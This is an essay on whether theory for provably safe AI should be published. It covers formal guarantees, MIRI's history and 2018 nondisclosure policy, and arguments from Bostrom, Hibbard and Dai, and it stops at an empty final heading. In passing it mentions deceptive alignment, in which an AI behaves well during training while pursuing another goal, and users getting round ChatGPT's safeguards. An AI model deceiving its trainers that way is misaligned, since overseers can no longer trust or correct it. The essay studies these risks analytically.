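# Should theory for provably safe AI be published? Secrecy, open scrutiny and the risk of helping unsafe builders

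## What a proof of AI safety would contain, and what could be kept secret

Research on provably safe AI aims to show, by mathematical proof alongside ordinary testing, that an AI system will stay within stated bounds. Since about 2010, researchers in this field have disagreed about whether to publish their findings. Publication lets outsiders check the mathematics and use it in their own systems, but some of the mathematics might also help unsafe projects build AI faster. Unsafe projects are groups that build powerful AI without adequate safety work, whether through carelessness, haste or ill will. The size of the risk depends on what a proof of safety contains and which parts of the work researchers could keep secret.

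### Friendly AI and the demand for proof

The early literature called the goal Friendly AI. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) defined it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". They wrote for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. "Provably friendly" means that a mathematical proof backs the claim that an AI is friendly.

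Researchers are interested in proof because an AI's goals need to stay stable. An AI that can write software can also rewrite its own, including the part that fixes its goals, and a mistake there could alter every later decision. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI that must make a million changes to its code in sequence without a catastrophic error. Suppose testing reduced the chance that each change damages the goals to one in a million, already a demanding standard. If those risks were independent, the chance of getting through every change unharmed would be (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the system would still be more likely to fail than not.

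A proof might avoid this arithmetic. In a 2005 mailing-list comment reproduced in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky observed that a long proof is as reliable as a short one if the underlying axioms are consistent, because its steps are not independent sources of failure. He and his co-authors thought strong guarantees about code might be feasible because a computer chip is an almost perfectly deterministic environment. They claimed less about the world outside the chip. Nobody could have shown by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. A proof of Friendliness would likewise cover what the AI is trying to do, given its knowledge, but would not guarantee the results.

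The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether testing had to fall short, pressing Yudkowsky on statistical guarantees in an October 2013 exchange transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Yudkowsky accepted such guarantees where future trials come from the same distribution as past ones, but he expected a superintelligent AI to operate in conditions that no earlier test had sampled. Steinhardt doubted that a system so easily disrupted by new conditions would work at all. His reply has some force, since robustness is part of competence, but a system can stay competent in a new setting and still pursue the wrong goal there.

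Experience with later systems gives some support to the worry about testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### The four pieces of a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proof that a system, as modelled and under stated assumptions, satisfies a stated property. It involves a model of the system and its surroundings, a specification (the precise statement of the property), the proof, and an implementation, which is the hardware and software that runs. Dalrymple and colleagues use much the same division for "guaranteed safe" AI, which needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces an auditable proof certificate. They also accept weaker results, such as a sound upper limit on the probability of violating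 the specification. Dalrymple (2023) set out a programme along these lines, Mathematics for Safe AI, for the British research agency ARIA. ARIA moved the programme into a different research area in August 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach among current research areas.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow in full. In its model, a car starts at a positive position p on a straight line. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, with immediate effect, and can change it at least every T seconds. The specification is that p > 0 at all times. The control rule permits any velocity for which p + Tv > 0, so the car would stay short of zero even if the controller did nothing more for the full T seconds.

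The proof is by induction. Between two decisions, the car's position after t seconds is p + tv, where t is at most T. This lies between p and p + Tv, which are both positive, so it is positive. The car's position is therefore still positive at the next decision, and the same argument applies again, however long the trip. For example, if T is half a second and the car is 10 metres from zero, the rule permits an approach at 18 metres per second. That leaves the car 1 metre away at the next decision, when the rule permits only approach speeds below 2 metres per second.

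If the controller responds late, after 0.7 seconds, the car ends up 2.6 metres past the line. The theorem is still true, but one of its assumptions has failed. Real cars also cannot change speed instantly. And the specification rules out only one kind of accident, so a car that brakes hard enough to obey it may be hit from behind.

The proof also leaves the implementation open, because it covers a rule for choosing velocities and not the software meant to follow it. Prebet and colleagues describe ways to close this gap. A runtime monitor can check each velocity the controller picks and switch to a fallback program when the check fails. If the controller is a neural network, a numerical analysis can sometimes show in advance that the network picks a permitted velocity at every positive position.

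In their full study, of a car on a highway, the simulator that came with the case study did not match the written specification. They tried to fix the mismatch and found numerous counterexamples to safe behaviour, which they took as a sign of faults in the environment where the networks had been trained.

A specification can look correct and still omit something obvious. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, considers the claim that a bouncing ball starting at height H never rises above H or sinks below the ground. As first written, the claim is false because it does not require the ball to start at rest, and a ball thrown upwards will rise above H. Trying to prove the claim exposes the missing condition. This is a benefit of formal work, but it extends only to conditions that affect the property someone thought to write down.

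Cryptographers had already met all these gaps. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, recounted the history in a 2013 article for the institute. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor large numbers, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the guarantee depends on assuming that it is. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked a user into decrypting a chosen message could break the scheme much more easily, which the formal requirements had not covered. Other attacks exploit a computer's power consumption, which security proofs don't usually cover. In 2009 researchers broke a "provably secure" signature scheme whose four-page proof contained an unnoticed error.

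Muehlhauser drew the same lesson for AI. He said in early 2013 that complete proofs of Friendliness are not possible and that safety would need several technical and social layers. In the October discussion he compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others and add redundant hardware. He thought Friendliness harder to specify than any security requirement, because it depends on unsettled philosophy. His article also included a bolder claim: "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." The encryption cases show that a system with a proof can fail, but they do not support the claim that every system without one will.

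### Reflective decision-making

The car's controller follows a fixed rule, so its designers can do all the reasoning from outside. An AI that rewrites itself would have to do some of that reasoning itself. Before it installs a new version of its planning software, it must judge what the new version will choose, even though that version may reason in ways the old one cannot follow. Reflective decision-making means choosing well when the chooser must reason about its own reasoning, its copies, its successors or changes to itself. Edge's profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes the theory he sought as a foundation for agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their code. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the idea with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. His refusal depends on knowing what the pill does, and an AI would need comparable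 knowledge of its own proposed changes. The mathematics involves decision theory and Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

People doubted from the start whether this theory mattered for real systems. In the phone and email exchange of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, argued that harmful side effects become very hard to rule out once a system can inspect and rewrite its own source code. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answered that this assumed one specific path to powerful AI. Dario Amodei, who was on the same call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suspected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague as concepts to apply to whatever would happen. If Karnofsky and Amodei were right, the theory would matter little to either careful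 or careless builders, and publishing it would make little difference.

### Code, capability methods and safety theory

A group working on safe AI may hold several kinds of knowledge, and the case for secrecy is different for each. Anyone who obtains running code, along with the learned parameters if the system is a neural network, can operate the system almost at once. Methods that raise capabilities (what an AI system can do, whether or not it is safe) take more effort to use, but they also apply to systems their inventors never saw. Safety theory consists of general results about how to make an AI safe or show that it is safe, not code or recipes for building one. In the car example, the controller's software is code, a technique that trains a driving network in half the time is a capability method, and the theorem about p + Tv is safety theory.

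Muehlhauser drew a similar distinction in his 2012 plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. He wrote that most of the team's work would concern AI architectures rather than "Friendliness theory", and that this work could become more dangerous if released to people less concerned with safety. If he is right, the strongest reasons for secrecy apply to architecture, and extending them to theory requires a further argument.

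That argument is about capability spillover, the help that a safety result gives to people who are making AI more capable. In the car example, a cautious designer can use the rule to work out which velocities to forbid, but a designer who cares only about speed can also use it to work out exactly how fast the car can approach the line before it must slow down. Some safety work reduces capability instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes methods that extract part of what a trained system has learned and turn it into formally verified code. It counts these as capability reduction because the verified program may hold only part of the original system's knowledge.

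A developer could publish the specification and the proof while keeping the implementation private. Outsiders could then check the reasoning, but they would have to take the developer's word that the running system matches the model used in the proof.

### The Singularity Institute, 2010 to 2013

The dispute developed at an organisation where Yudkowsky and his colleagues held an unusual view of how powerful AI would arrive. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which new insights would solve and faster hardware alone would not. If so, a small group with the right theory might build the first powerful AI, and a published idea might supply the one thing a rival group lacked.

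In 2012, Muehlhauser planned to recruit mathematicians at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. He wanted them committed enough that a hedge fund or Google could not hire them away with "all their potentially dangerous knowledge". By his account, the institute that hoped to host this team had the troubles of a non-profit with less than $1 million a year.

According to Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), the institute's supporters thought the developer of a finished theory could either use it to build a Friendly AI directly or spread it so that other groups would be more likely to build one. Secrecy suits the first use, but the second requires releasing the theory in some form. Karnofsky thought the argument skipped important steps. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky doubted that handing safety results to an arbitrary project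 shortly before it finished would work, because he believed builders had to design for safety from the ground up.

Confidence in the small-group picture varied even inside the institute. Muehlhauser said in early 2013 that the institute's design would probably not be ahead of others, and by October he thought the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning". MIRI nonetheless adopted a policy in 2018 of keeping most results internal by default.

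In 2026, large companies build frontier AI systems by training neural networks with enormous amounts of data and computing power. A rival who learned a new theorem would still need both, so safety theory is a smaller part of what an unsafe project lacks than it would have been in the world the institute expected.

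## The case for publishing safety theory

Supporters of publication can argue that a new theorem would do little to help an unsafe project. They can also argue that safety theory, unlike the code for a powerful AI, helps careful builders more than reckless ones and does the most good when everyone has it.

### Why a proof differs from a program

When only one group has the code for a powerful AI, it alone decides whether the system is safe enough to launch. Once the code is published, everyone with suitable hardware makes that decision separately. One launch is enough to affect everyone, so the outcome depends on the hastiest group. Suppose twenty groups have the code and each has a 5% chance of launching it too early. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one launches too early is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

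A proof can't be deployed on its own. For example, a builder who has only the theorem about the car's position still lacks a car, a controller and a trained network.

A proof also takes work to apply. The builder must write down a model of the system, check that the assumptions hold and often accept a limit on performance, such as the limit on the car's speed. Careless builders are the most likely to skip this work, so most people who use safety theory will already care about safety. Code doesn't screen out careless builders in the same way, because running a program takes far less effort than understanding it.

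The final premise is that if one badly built AI could do harm worldwide, a careful builder is at risk from everyone else's mistakes and benefits when rivals take the same precautions. Suppose five projects each launch an AI, and each AI has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.9^5, or about 59%. It rises to 62% if one project halves its own risk with a theory that it keeps private, and to 77% if all five apply the theory.

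This premise would fail in the scenario the Singularity Institute had in mind, where the first powerful AI might determine the future before a second one existed. A private safety theory could then protect everyone, provided its owner built that first AI.

Publishing safety theory also helps less if rivals read it and ignore it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a builder who chose the safe design might lose the lead, and publishing the design would not change that. But theory could help by reducing the time needed to make an AI safe. Bostrom also described a team that needs six more months to design, build and test its controls after the rest of its AI works. A team with a two-month lead would lose it by waiting that long, but could keep it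 if published theory cut the six months to one. Theory would save less time if some of the control work depends on details of the finished system, as Bostrom thought possible.

### Open-source AI and the four conditions

In an online exchange of about 2010, two people who followed the institute's work argued over whether to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. One thought it would be disastrous, because people who received the source code could inspect it for errors but could also change the AI's goals to suit themselves and launch it. This critic would have preferred to let trustworthy people study the code in a controlled setting, without taking copies, but worried that even this would reveal the AI's existence and invite espionage or attack.

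The defender replied that openness spreads power. They most wanted to prevent a disreputable organisation from gaining a large and lasting lead. They argued that shared code makes such a lead harder to build, and that developers would race with or without it. They added that many of the software industry's worst abuses seemed to come from companies with secret code. When the developers of an open-source office suite stopped trusting its new custodian, Oracle, they copied the code and continued independently as LibreOffice. The critic answered that copying code helps people who lack good software, but does not stop someone else from running software that harms them.

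OpenAI's founders made a similar case for spreading power in 2015. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether open release would empower "Dr. Evil". In the interview excerpt in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Sam Altman replied that most humans are good and that together they can contain the bad ones. Elon Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

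The critic in the earlier exchange thought that openness would defend against a dominant bad actor only if four conditions held, and gave each a probability:

- AI never reaches a point at which it improves itself explosively (0.4).
- Everyone shares source code, under enforcement strong enough that no bad organisation combines open code with secret improvements (0.2).
- Competing AIs remain in a stable balance of power at every stage of their development (0.05).
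- Nobody can make an AI more powerful by giving up some of the stability of its goals (0.5).

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

The four conditions are probably not independent. Explosive improvement in one AI would upset any balance of power, so a balance that lasts through every stage more or less implies that no explosion happens. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore counts the same risk twice. On the critic's figures, the chance of both would be 0.05 instead of 0.02, which raises the total to 0.005, or 1 in 200. Secret improvements and weakened goals would also threaten the balance. If a stable balance implied all three other conditions, the total would be 0.05. It cannot be higher, because four conditions together are never more likely than the least likely of them.

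Even 1 in 20 is a poor chance, but the critic gave no matching estimate of how well a world of secret projects would turn out, so the two policies can't be compared. The defender expected some organisations to keep their code secret, and thought this even more likely than the critic did. They still favoured openness because they claimed only that it made a balance of power more likely. The 2015 plan for OpenAI was not designed to meet the condition on sharing either. Altman said that people who repurposed the company's work would not have to share what they made.

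Most of the critic's objection concerns code that people can run, and little of it applies to safety theory. If an AI might improve itself explosively, its builders need the theory beforehand, which is a reason to spread it early. Nobody has to enforce sharing, because a project that keeps its code secret can still use a published safety theorem to become safer. The benefits also don't require a balance of power among AIs. The condition about goal stability does apply to theory. If builders can gain power by accepting less stable goals, some won't use the theory, and they may win a close race.

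Internal OpenAI correspondence, made public in March 2024, contains a narrower version of the objection: if AI might improve very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then releasing everything would help an unscrupulous builder who had a great deal of hardware. Publishing only the safety theory is different, because good theory could reduce the extra difficulty of building safely.

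### Who gains from each kind of disclosure

Comparing careful, careless and hostile builders makes these differences easier to see. The table also includes a row for specifications and goals, which a developer could publish without releasing code or proofs.

| What a developer publishes | Careful builder | Careless builder | Hostile builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Can study it, but must now compete with everyone else who has it | Can launch it almost at once | Can change its goals and launch it |
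| Capability methods | Makes faster progress, but has less time for safety work | Makes faster progress | Makes faster progress, given enough hardware |
| Safety theory | Can build it into a design | Gains safety only by doing the work; may pick up useful ideas about capabilities | May gain firmer control over a harmful system; may pick up useful ideas about capabilities |
| Specification and goals | Can judge whether to cooperate | Gains little | May find cases that the specification omits |

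The case for publication is strongest for the careless builder in the third row. Someone who ignores a safety theorem is no more dangerous than before, unless the paper also contains ideas that speed up their work.

Hostile builders are a bigger problem. Mathematics that keeps an AI's goals stable may work whatever those goals are, so a would-be dictator could use it too. One participant in the discussions of about 2010 thought that an AI working properly for someone else was probably a greater risk than an accident. Another worried more about well-meaning people who make mistakes, because they wanted to write the goals that would govern the universe, while malicious people would want to rule the Earth for a while.

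If the main worry is that well-meaning builders will make mistakes, there is a strong reason to publish safety theory, because they are the people most likely to read and apply it. There is some reason to withhold work that would make an AI more obedient if the main worry is that a tyrant will use it. But a tyrant without that work may still build an AI, and nobody would be able to control it.

Another worry in the same discussions was that publishing is unfair to well-meaning developers, because hostile ones can use their work and share nothing in return. A supporter of openness replied that sharing requires a sacrifice, which makes it a credible sign of good intentions. Groups that share could then recognise and help one another, while a secretive group would get the published material but no technical support. This reply is doubtful for code, since a hostile group with a working program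 may not need support. It is more convincing for theory, which is hard to apply without help from people who understand it.

### Fox's question to the institute

The institute's own fears can be a reason to publish. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) summarised what he called its "Scary Idea" as the claim that an advanced AI built without a provably Friendly architecture will probably improve itself very rapidly, and that its values will then probably be too far from human ones for people to be happy or even survive. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises. Anyone who accepts them should think that every builder of advanced AI needs the theory, including whoever finishes first.

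In early 2013 Joshua Fox asked Muehlhauser why the institute would keep any of its research secret if it wanted other people to collaborate on safety mechanisms and use them. Fox accepted that builders must design for safety from the start, but he saw no reason to expect the institute's design to be ahead of others. Muehlhauser conceded the point, which matters because a secret theory does no good if another group builds the AI first, unless the theory's owner shares it with that group.

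Muehlhauser replied that the institute had to decide case by case. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to consider whether to publish one piece of research. He thought many questions carried little risk, and Yudkowsky was already writing a public series on open problems in Friendly AI. Muehlhauser also wanted to build relationships with leading AGI researchers and share the institute's work with them, while watching for information hazards, which are harms caused by spreading true information.

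He also favoured telling other projects about safety ideas, though he said Yudkowsky might disagree. He expected this to achieve little at that stage, because the institute would need clearer arguments and more progress to persuade even 10% of the most intelligent AI researchers. Publication may therefore achieve less than the five-project arithmetic suggests, since the larger gain depends on rivals applying the theory.

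Deciding case by case is reasonable only if the people deciding can recognise a dangerous result, and Muehlhauser offered no test for this. He also partly acknowledged a weakness in his plan to work with leading researchers, since he thought the people then working on AGI probably would not be the ones to build it. The institute can share work privately only with people it has already identified, so it would miss a builder who enters the field ten years later. A published paper could reach that builder.

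### Hibbard's political argument

The arguments so far favour publication because it gets useful mathematics to builders, but Bill Hibbard was more concerned with protecting everyone else. In *Open Source AI*, an undated paper from 2007 or later, Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compared AI designers to elected officials and company directors, who make decisions on other people's behalf. Such people may serve themselves instead, and he considered transparency essential to preventing this. Superhuman AI would affect everyone, so he argued that its designers and funders represent all of humanity, "whether they like it or not". He wanted law and public opinion to recognise this role and require an open-source design.

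Hibbard also found the institute's politics puzzling. It wanted AI to meet strict constraints, but its long-time leader had expressed contempt for politics and public opinion. Hibbard asked who would enforce the constraints if governments did not. The need for enforcement is a practical reason to publish safety theory in particular, because a legislature cannot easily require a standard that only one private group has read, and citizens cannot argue about whether such a standard protects the right things.

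Hibbard wanted openness whether or not friendliness could be proved. If a proof was impossible, he wanted many people to search the design for flaws. If a proof was possible, they could look for errors in it and check that the design met the proof's conditions.

He recognised that open-source AI might help malicious and incompetent people. He answered that benign and competent builders should outcompete them, and that well-designed AIs should then prevent harmful ones. He expected progress to be gradual, with perhaps years or decades between human-level AI and an explosive increase in intelligence. He thought this would give democratic governments time to respond, and that their resources would let them win the race. This argument fails if progress is sudden or governments respond slowly.

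He also rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, whose details governments keep secret, arguably to humanity's benefit. Such weapons only destroy, so the elites who control them have reasons not to use them. An elite that controlled a superintelligent AI could use it selfishly and become more powerful without losing any productive capacity. Secrecy about AI therefore requires more trust in the people who keep the secrets.

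Hibbard's case for transparency is stronger than his case for releasing code. Voters can supervise a central bank without being able to run one, and the public could likewise debate an AI's goals, specification and safety argument without receiving a copy of the system. Inspectors would need some access to the code to confirm that the running system matches those documents, but this wouldn't require general release. His evidence that openness improves behaviour came from his own scientific visualisation software, which he made open source from 1989. Its users were helpful and his fears never came true, but he admitted this was anecdotal, and few people would want to misuse a program for drawing weather data.

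### Bostrom's verdict and its proviso

Bostrom separated the kinds of openness that Hibbard had joined together, and reached different conclusions about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He worried that openness about science and code could make the race closer near the end of AI development, when a leading project might need to pause. But he wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it does not lead to too much openness of the other kinds.

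One of Bostrom's reasons is that safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Outsiders have less to gain privately from making a company's AI more effective, so a larger share of their effort might go into making it safe. They may also notice risks that insiders have talked themselves out of seeing. Bostrom allowed that the argument could reverse for an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group, because less conscientious newcomers might dilute its focus. But he added that most groups will think they are exceptional, whether or not they are. The Singularity Institute had good grounds for believing that it cared more about safety than most AI developers did, but because it believed this, it needed to be careful about applying the exception to itself.

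Bostrom expected safety work to be fairly open anyway, so he thought that more openness across AI research might speed up other work more than safety work and leave less time to prepare. MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy went against his expectation, when large companies had been presenting their AI research at conferences for years. If capability methods circulate freely and safety theory does not, secrecy slows the work that careful builders need most.

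His proviso still allows for MIRI's choice. The content of a safety result can itself help unsafe builders, as the car theorem could help a designer who cared only about speed. For example, a method that lets an AI judge proposed changes to its own code might keep its goals stable and also make it better at improving itself.

A paper can also show rivals how far its authors have got, even if it doesn't help them design a system. Bostrom cited a simple model in which more information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. A proof about a kind of system that rivals had thought was years away could have that effect.

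Bostrom did not say how much spillover would be too much, and the answer depends on who uses the theory. In the five-project example, three careful projects might apply a published theory and halve their risk, while two careless ones ignore the safety content and borrow ideas that make their systems more dangerous. Publication would still be safer than leaving the theory with one project, as long as each careless project's risk rose from 10% to less than about 15%. If only two projects applied the theory and three were careless, the limit would fall to about 12%.

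Two researchers could therefore accept Bostrom's verdict and still disagree about whether to publish a paper on reflective decision-making. One might publish it, thinking the topic too remote from working systems to help anyone build them. The other might think it supplies a missing part of self-improving AI and withhold the paper, because a careless builder could use that part and ignore the rest.

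## The case for keeping safety theory private

Someone who accepts Bostrom's proviso still has to judge which safety results would help an unsafe project. Supporters of secrecy doubt that anyone can judge this in advance. They also argue that researchers think more freely in private, and that an incomplete safety result can give builders false confidence. MIRI kept most of its research private from 2018, and its experience is the best available evidence of how secrecy works in practice.

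### How safe problems lead to unsafe ones

In 2012 the Singularity Institute was considering having outsiders work openly on the safer problems while a closed team handled the rest. Wei Dai, an independent researcher whose ideas had influenced the institute's work on decision theory, saw two difficulties with this.

Dai argued that it is hard to know beforehand whether a problem is safe to work on, and hard to stop once research gathers momentum. He gave his own work as an example. He had begun to worry that decision theory research might be dangerous, but was having trouble getting even himself to stop.

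The other difficulty was that the problems are connected, so people who start on a safe one become curious about the next. Dai's chain began with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. To build such an AI, researchers need an account of what a preference is. This leads to decision theory, because preferences show up in choices, and then to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that logic already settles but that nobody has had time to work out. An AI trying to predict what a copy of itself will do faces this uncertainty, since the answer follows from its own code but it may be unable to run all that code in time. The question about human values has then become one about how any mind with limited computing power should reason, and an unsafe project could use the answer too.

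The institute could choose discreet people for its own team, but Dai expected its publications to attract other researchers, some of whom would leak dangerous results or publish them to build an academic reputation. If each researcher had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a team of five would have a 95% chance of avoiding any such release, but a field of 200 would have only a 13% chance. Dai concluded that the institute would have to stop encouraging open research well before a closed project began.

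The institute's side accepted both points, and Yudkowsky already seemed set on a small closed team. Dai found this confusing, because the institute was also supporting research associates who could publish and promoting a list of open problems. He was told that open work had benefits as well as drawbacks. He answered that the benefits were significant only if there was a good chance of building a Friendly AI before an unsafe project succeeded. If that chance was tiny, open research would mainly bring unsafe AI closer and leave less time for other routes to safety, such as first making humans more intelligent. Vladimir Nesov, who was also in the discussion, thought the theory was still too undeveloped to make private yet.

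Dai's two difficulties are good reasons to doubt that anyone can separate safe research from dangerous research. They don't show that the research as a whole does more harm than good, because the benefits of a theorem are also hard to foresee. Dai's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his low estimate of the chance of success.

According to Dai's later account, Yudkowsky once considered withholding timeless decision theory, his theory for agents whose choices others can predict or copy, to test whether other people could do this kind of research. He dropped hints in public and asked the institute's staff to work out his idea. None of them got very close before Dai posted a theory of his own, which combined a guess at Yudkowsky's idea with his own work and other online discussions. The episode suggests that such a theory could stay secret for a while because few people can reinvent it,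 but that a few hints can be enough for the right outsider.

### MIRI's 2018 policy

Similar worries led MIRI to make its research nondisclosed by default. Nate Soares (2018), its executive director, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Previously, researchers had needed a reason to withhold results.

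Soares described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", meaning reaching the point where people can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He hoped this would lead to a theory of alignment, the newer name for the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend. He then compared two pieces of mathematics that such a theory might resemble.

The safer possibility was that safety theory would resemble interval arithmetic. Computers usually round their answers without reporting how large the error is. In interval arithmetic, each operation takes lower and upper bounds on its inputs and returns bounds on the answer. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. This doesn't speed up a calculation, and its only use is to keep track of the error. If safety theory was like this, Soares thought MIRI should distribute it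 as widely as possible and encourage capabilities researchers to adopt it.

The more worrying possibility was that safety theory would resemble probability theory. A programmer can build a classifier that picks out photographs of cats without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. Safety theory might likewise be useless to an unsafe project today but suggest new ways to build AI later.

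Soares found both outcomes plausible and thought it very difficult to predict which ideas a given insight would lead to. He therefore favoured delaying releases, perhaps for a very long time. This is the same as Dai's first difficulty, but Soares thought its importance depended on how soon AGI would arrive. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already close to producing AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of their effect would come from applying them directly to the safety of deep-learning systems. MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if there was little.

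Probability theory is essential to machine learning, but mathematicians began to develop it in the seventeenth century, about three hundred years earlier. Even an essential idea can take far too long to matter in a race that may end within a decade or two. By autumn 2023 many at MIRI expected a short race. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) reports a poll of most of its researchers, whose median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. On Soares's reasoning, such a short timeline weakened the case for secrecy.

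### Thinking in private

The policy's second purpose was to help researchers think freely, whether or not their results were dangerous. Soares reported that MIRI researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet thought through. When MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a lengthy approval process, people said they thought more freely and their brainstorming went further. Researchers could tell colleagues about an idea and then examine their fears about it before telling the public, which helped even when a fear later looked silly.

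The evidence for this effect is weak. It consists of reports from people who already believed in the policy, with no comparison of how much good research they did with and without it. Still, it is plausible that people think less freely when they censor themselves. Avoiding this doesn't require lasting secrecy, because researchers who have talked freely in private can still publish the harmless results a few months later.

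Soares also thought early publication would be a poor use of time. He compared MIRI's current ideas to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electromagnetism but could express his intuitions only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could reasonably ignore the notes and wait for the equations, and that MIRI could wait to publish until its ideas were clearer.

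The comparison also supports publishing. As Soares recounted, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had shared his work only with a small group of colleagues, its usefulness would have depended on whether one of them had Maxwell's talents. Most readers would have gained little from MIRI's rough notes, but we can infer little from that about what the best-placed reader might have done with them.

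### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge their abilities, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would get less useful feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and prospective donors would see less of the work they were paying for. Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and cause some social friction. People outside MIRI who were working on the same problems would lose access to its new ideas, which Soares considered a real drawback, although he wasn't very worried about slowing other researchers down in general. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to duplicate it.

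MIRI hoped to offset some of the harm that keeping its research private would do to hiring, but expected to bear most of the policy's other drawbacks in full. It had not adopted the policy years earlier because it had then depended more on outreach and had less money.

MIRI was cautious about releasing its work even before it adopted the policy. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that MIRI had "paranoidly" checked that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Salamon noted that it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which she considered an even more extreme example.

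MIRI published both logical induction and functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory. In 2018 Soares observed that machine-learning researchers were not using either. He had not expected them to, since the theories were meant to clear up confusion. Their lack of use is only mild evidence that the checks were unnecessary, because a few years is a short time to judge whether an idea resembles probability theory.

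### When half an answer is worse than none

Another argument for secrecy applies even to a safety result that doesn't advance capabilities. Suppose a researcher publishes a solution to a large part of the alignment problem, and several wealthy organisations wrongly conclude that the whole problem is solved. They may launch a powerful AI before anyone solves the rest or persuades them of their mistake. An online discussion gave the example of a method that correctly specifies what an AI should aim for but does nothing about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal.

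The car theorem from earlier could mislead someone in the same way. A buyer who hears only that the car is "proved safe" may not realise that another vehicle can still hit it from behind.

A critic of the argument answered that the researcher could publish the method together with its flaws. The proponent replied that this would do little to sway readers who don't believe the missing part is a real problem. The critic also expected the leading companies to go ahead whether or not a solution existed, and the proponent mostly came to agree. This concession matters a great deal because the effect of publishing depends on what builders would otherwise have done. Suppose an AI built today would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a partial solution would cut the risk to 20% but persuade every builder to launch. Publication would then reduce the risk from a builder who would have launched anyway,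 but add a 20% risk from one who would have waited and so, at least for the time being, posed none. It would increase the overall risk only if the chance that the builder would have waited was more than one in three.

Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) makes a related argument about safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can easily see and understand, which Dai called legible. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while such a problem is clearly unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for obscure problems that they haven't noticed. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. He recommended making the obscure problems easier to understand, which he thought almost as good as solving them.

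Some readers doubted that visible problems stop anyone. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai himself noted a reply he attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may need to solve the visible problems first to learn how to solve the obscure ones.

Dai's newer argument gives little reason to hide theory about reflective decision-making. Few company leaders are delaying a product until someone proves a theorem about self-modifying agents, so a proof would not remove an obstacle they can see. The argument also gives a reason to publish clear descriptions of what remains unsolved, even for someone who would keep the solutions private. In 2012, Dai worried instead about what decision theory might teach the builders of unsafe AI.

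### Leake's call to stop publishing

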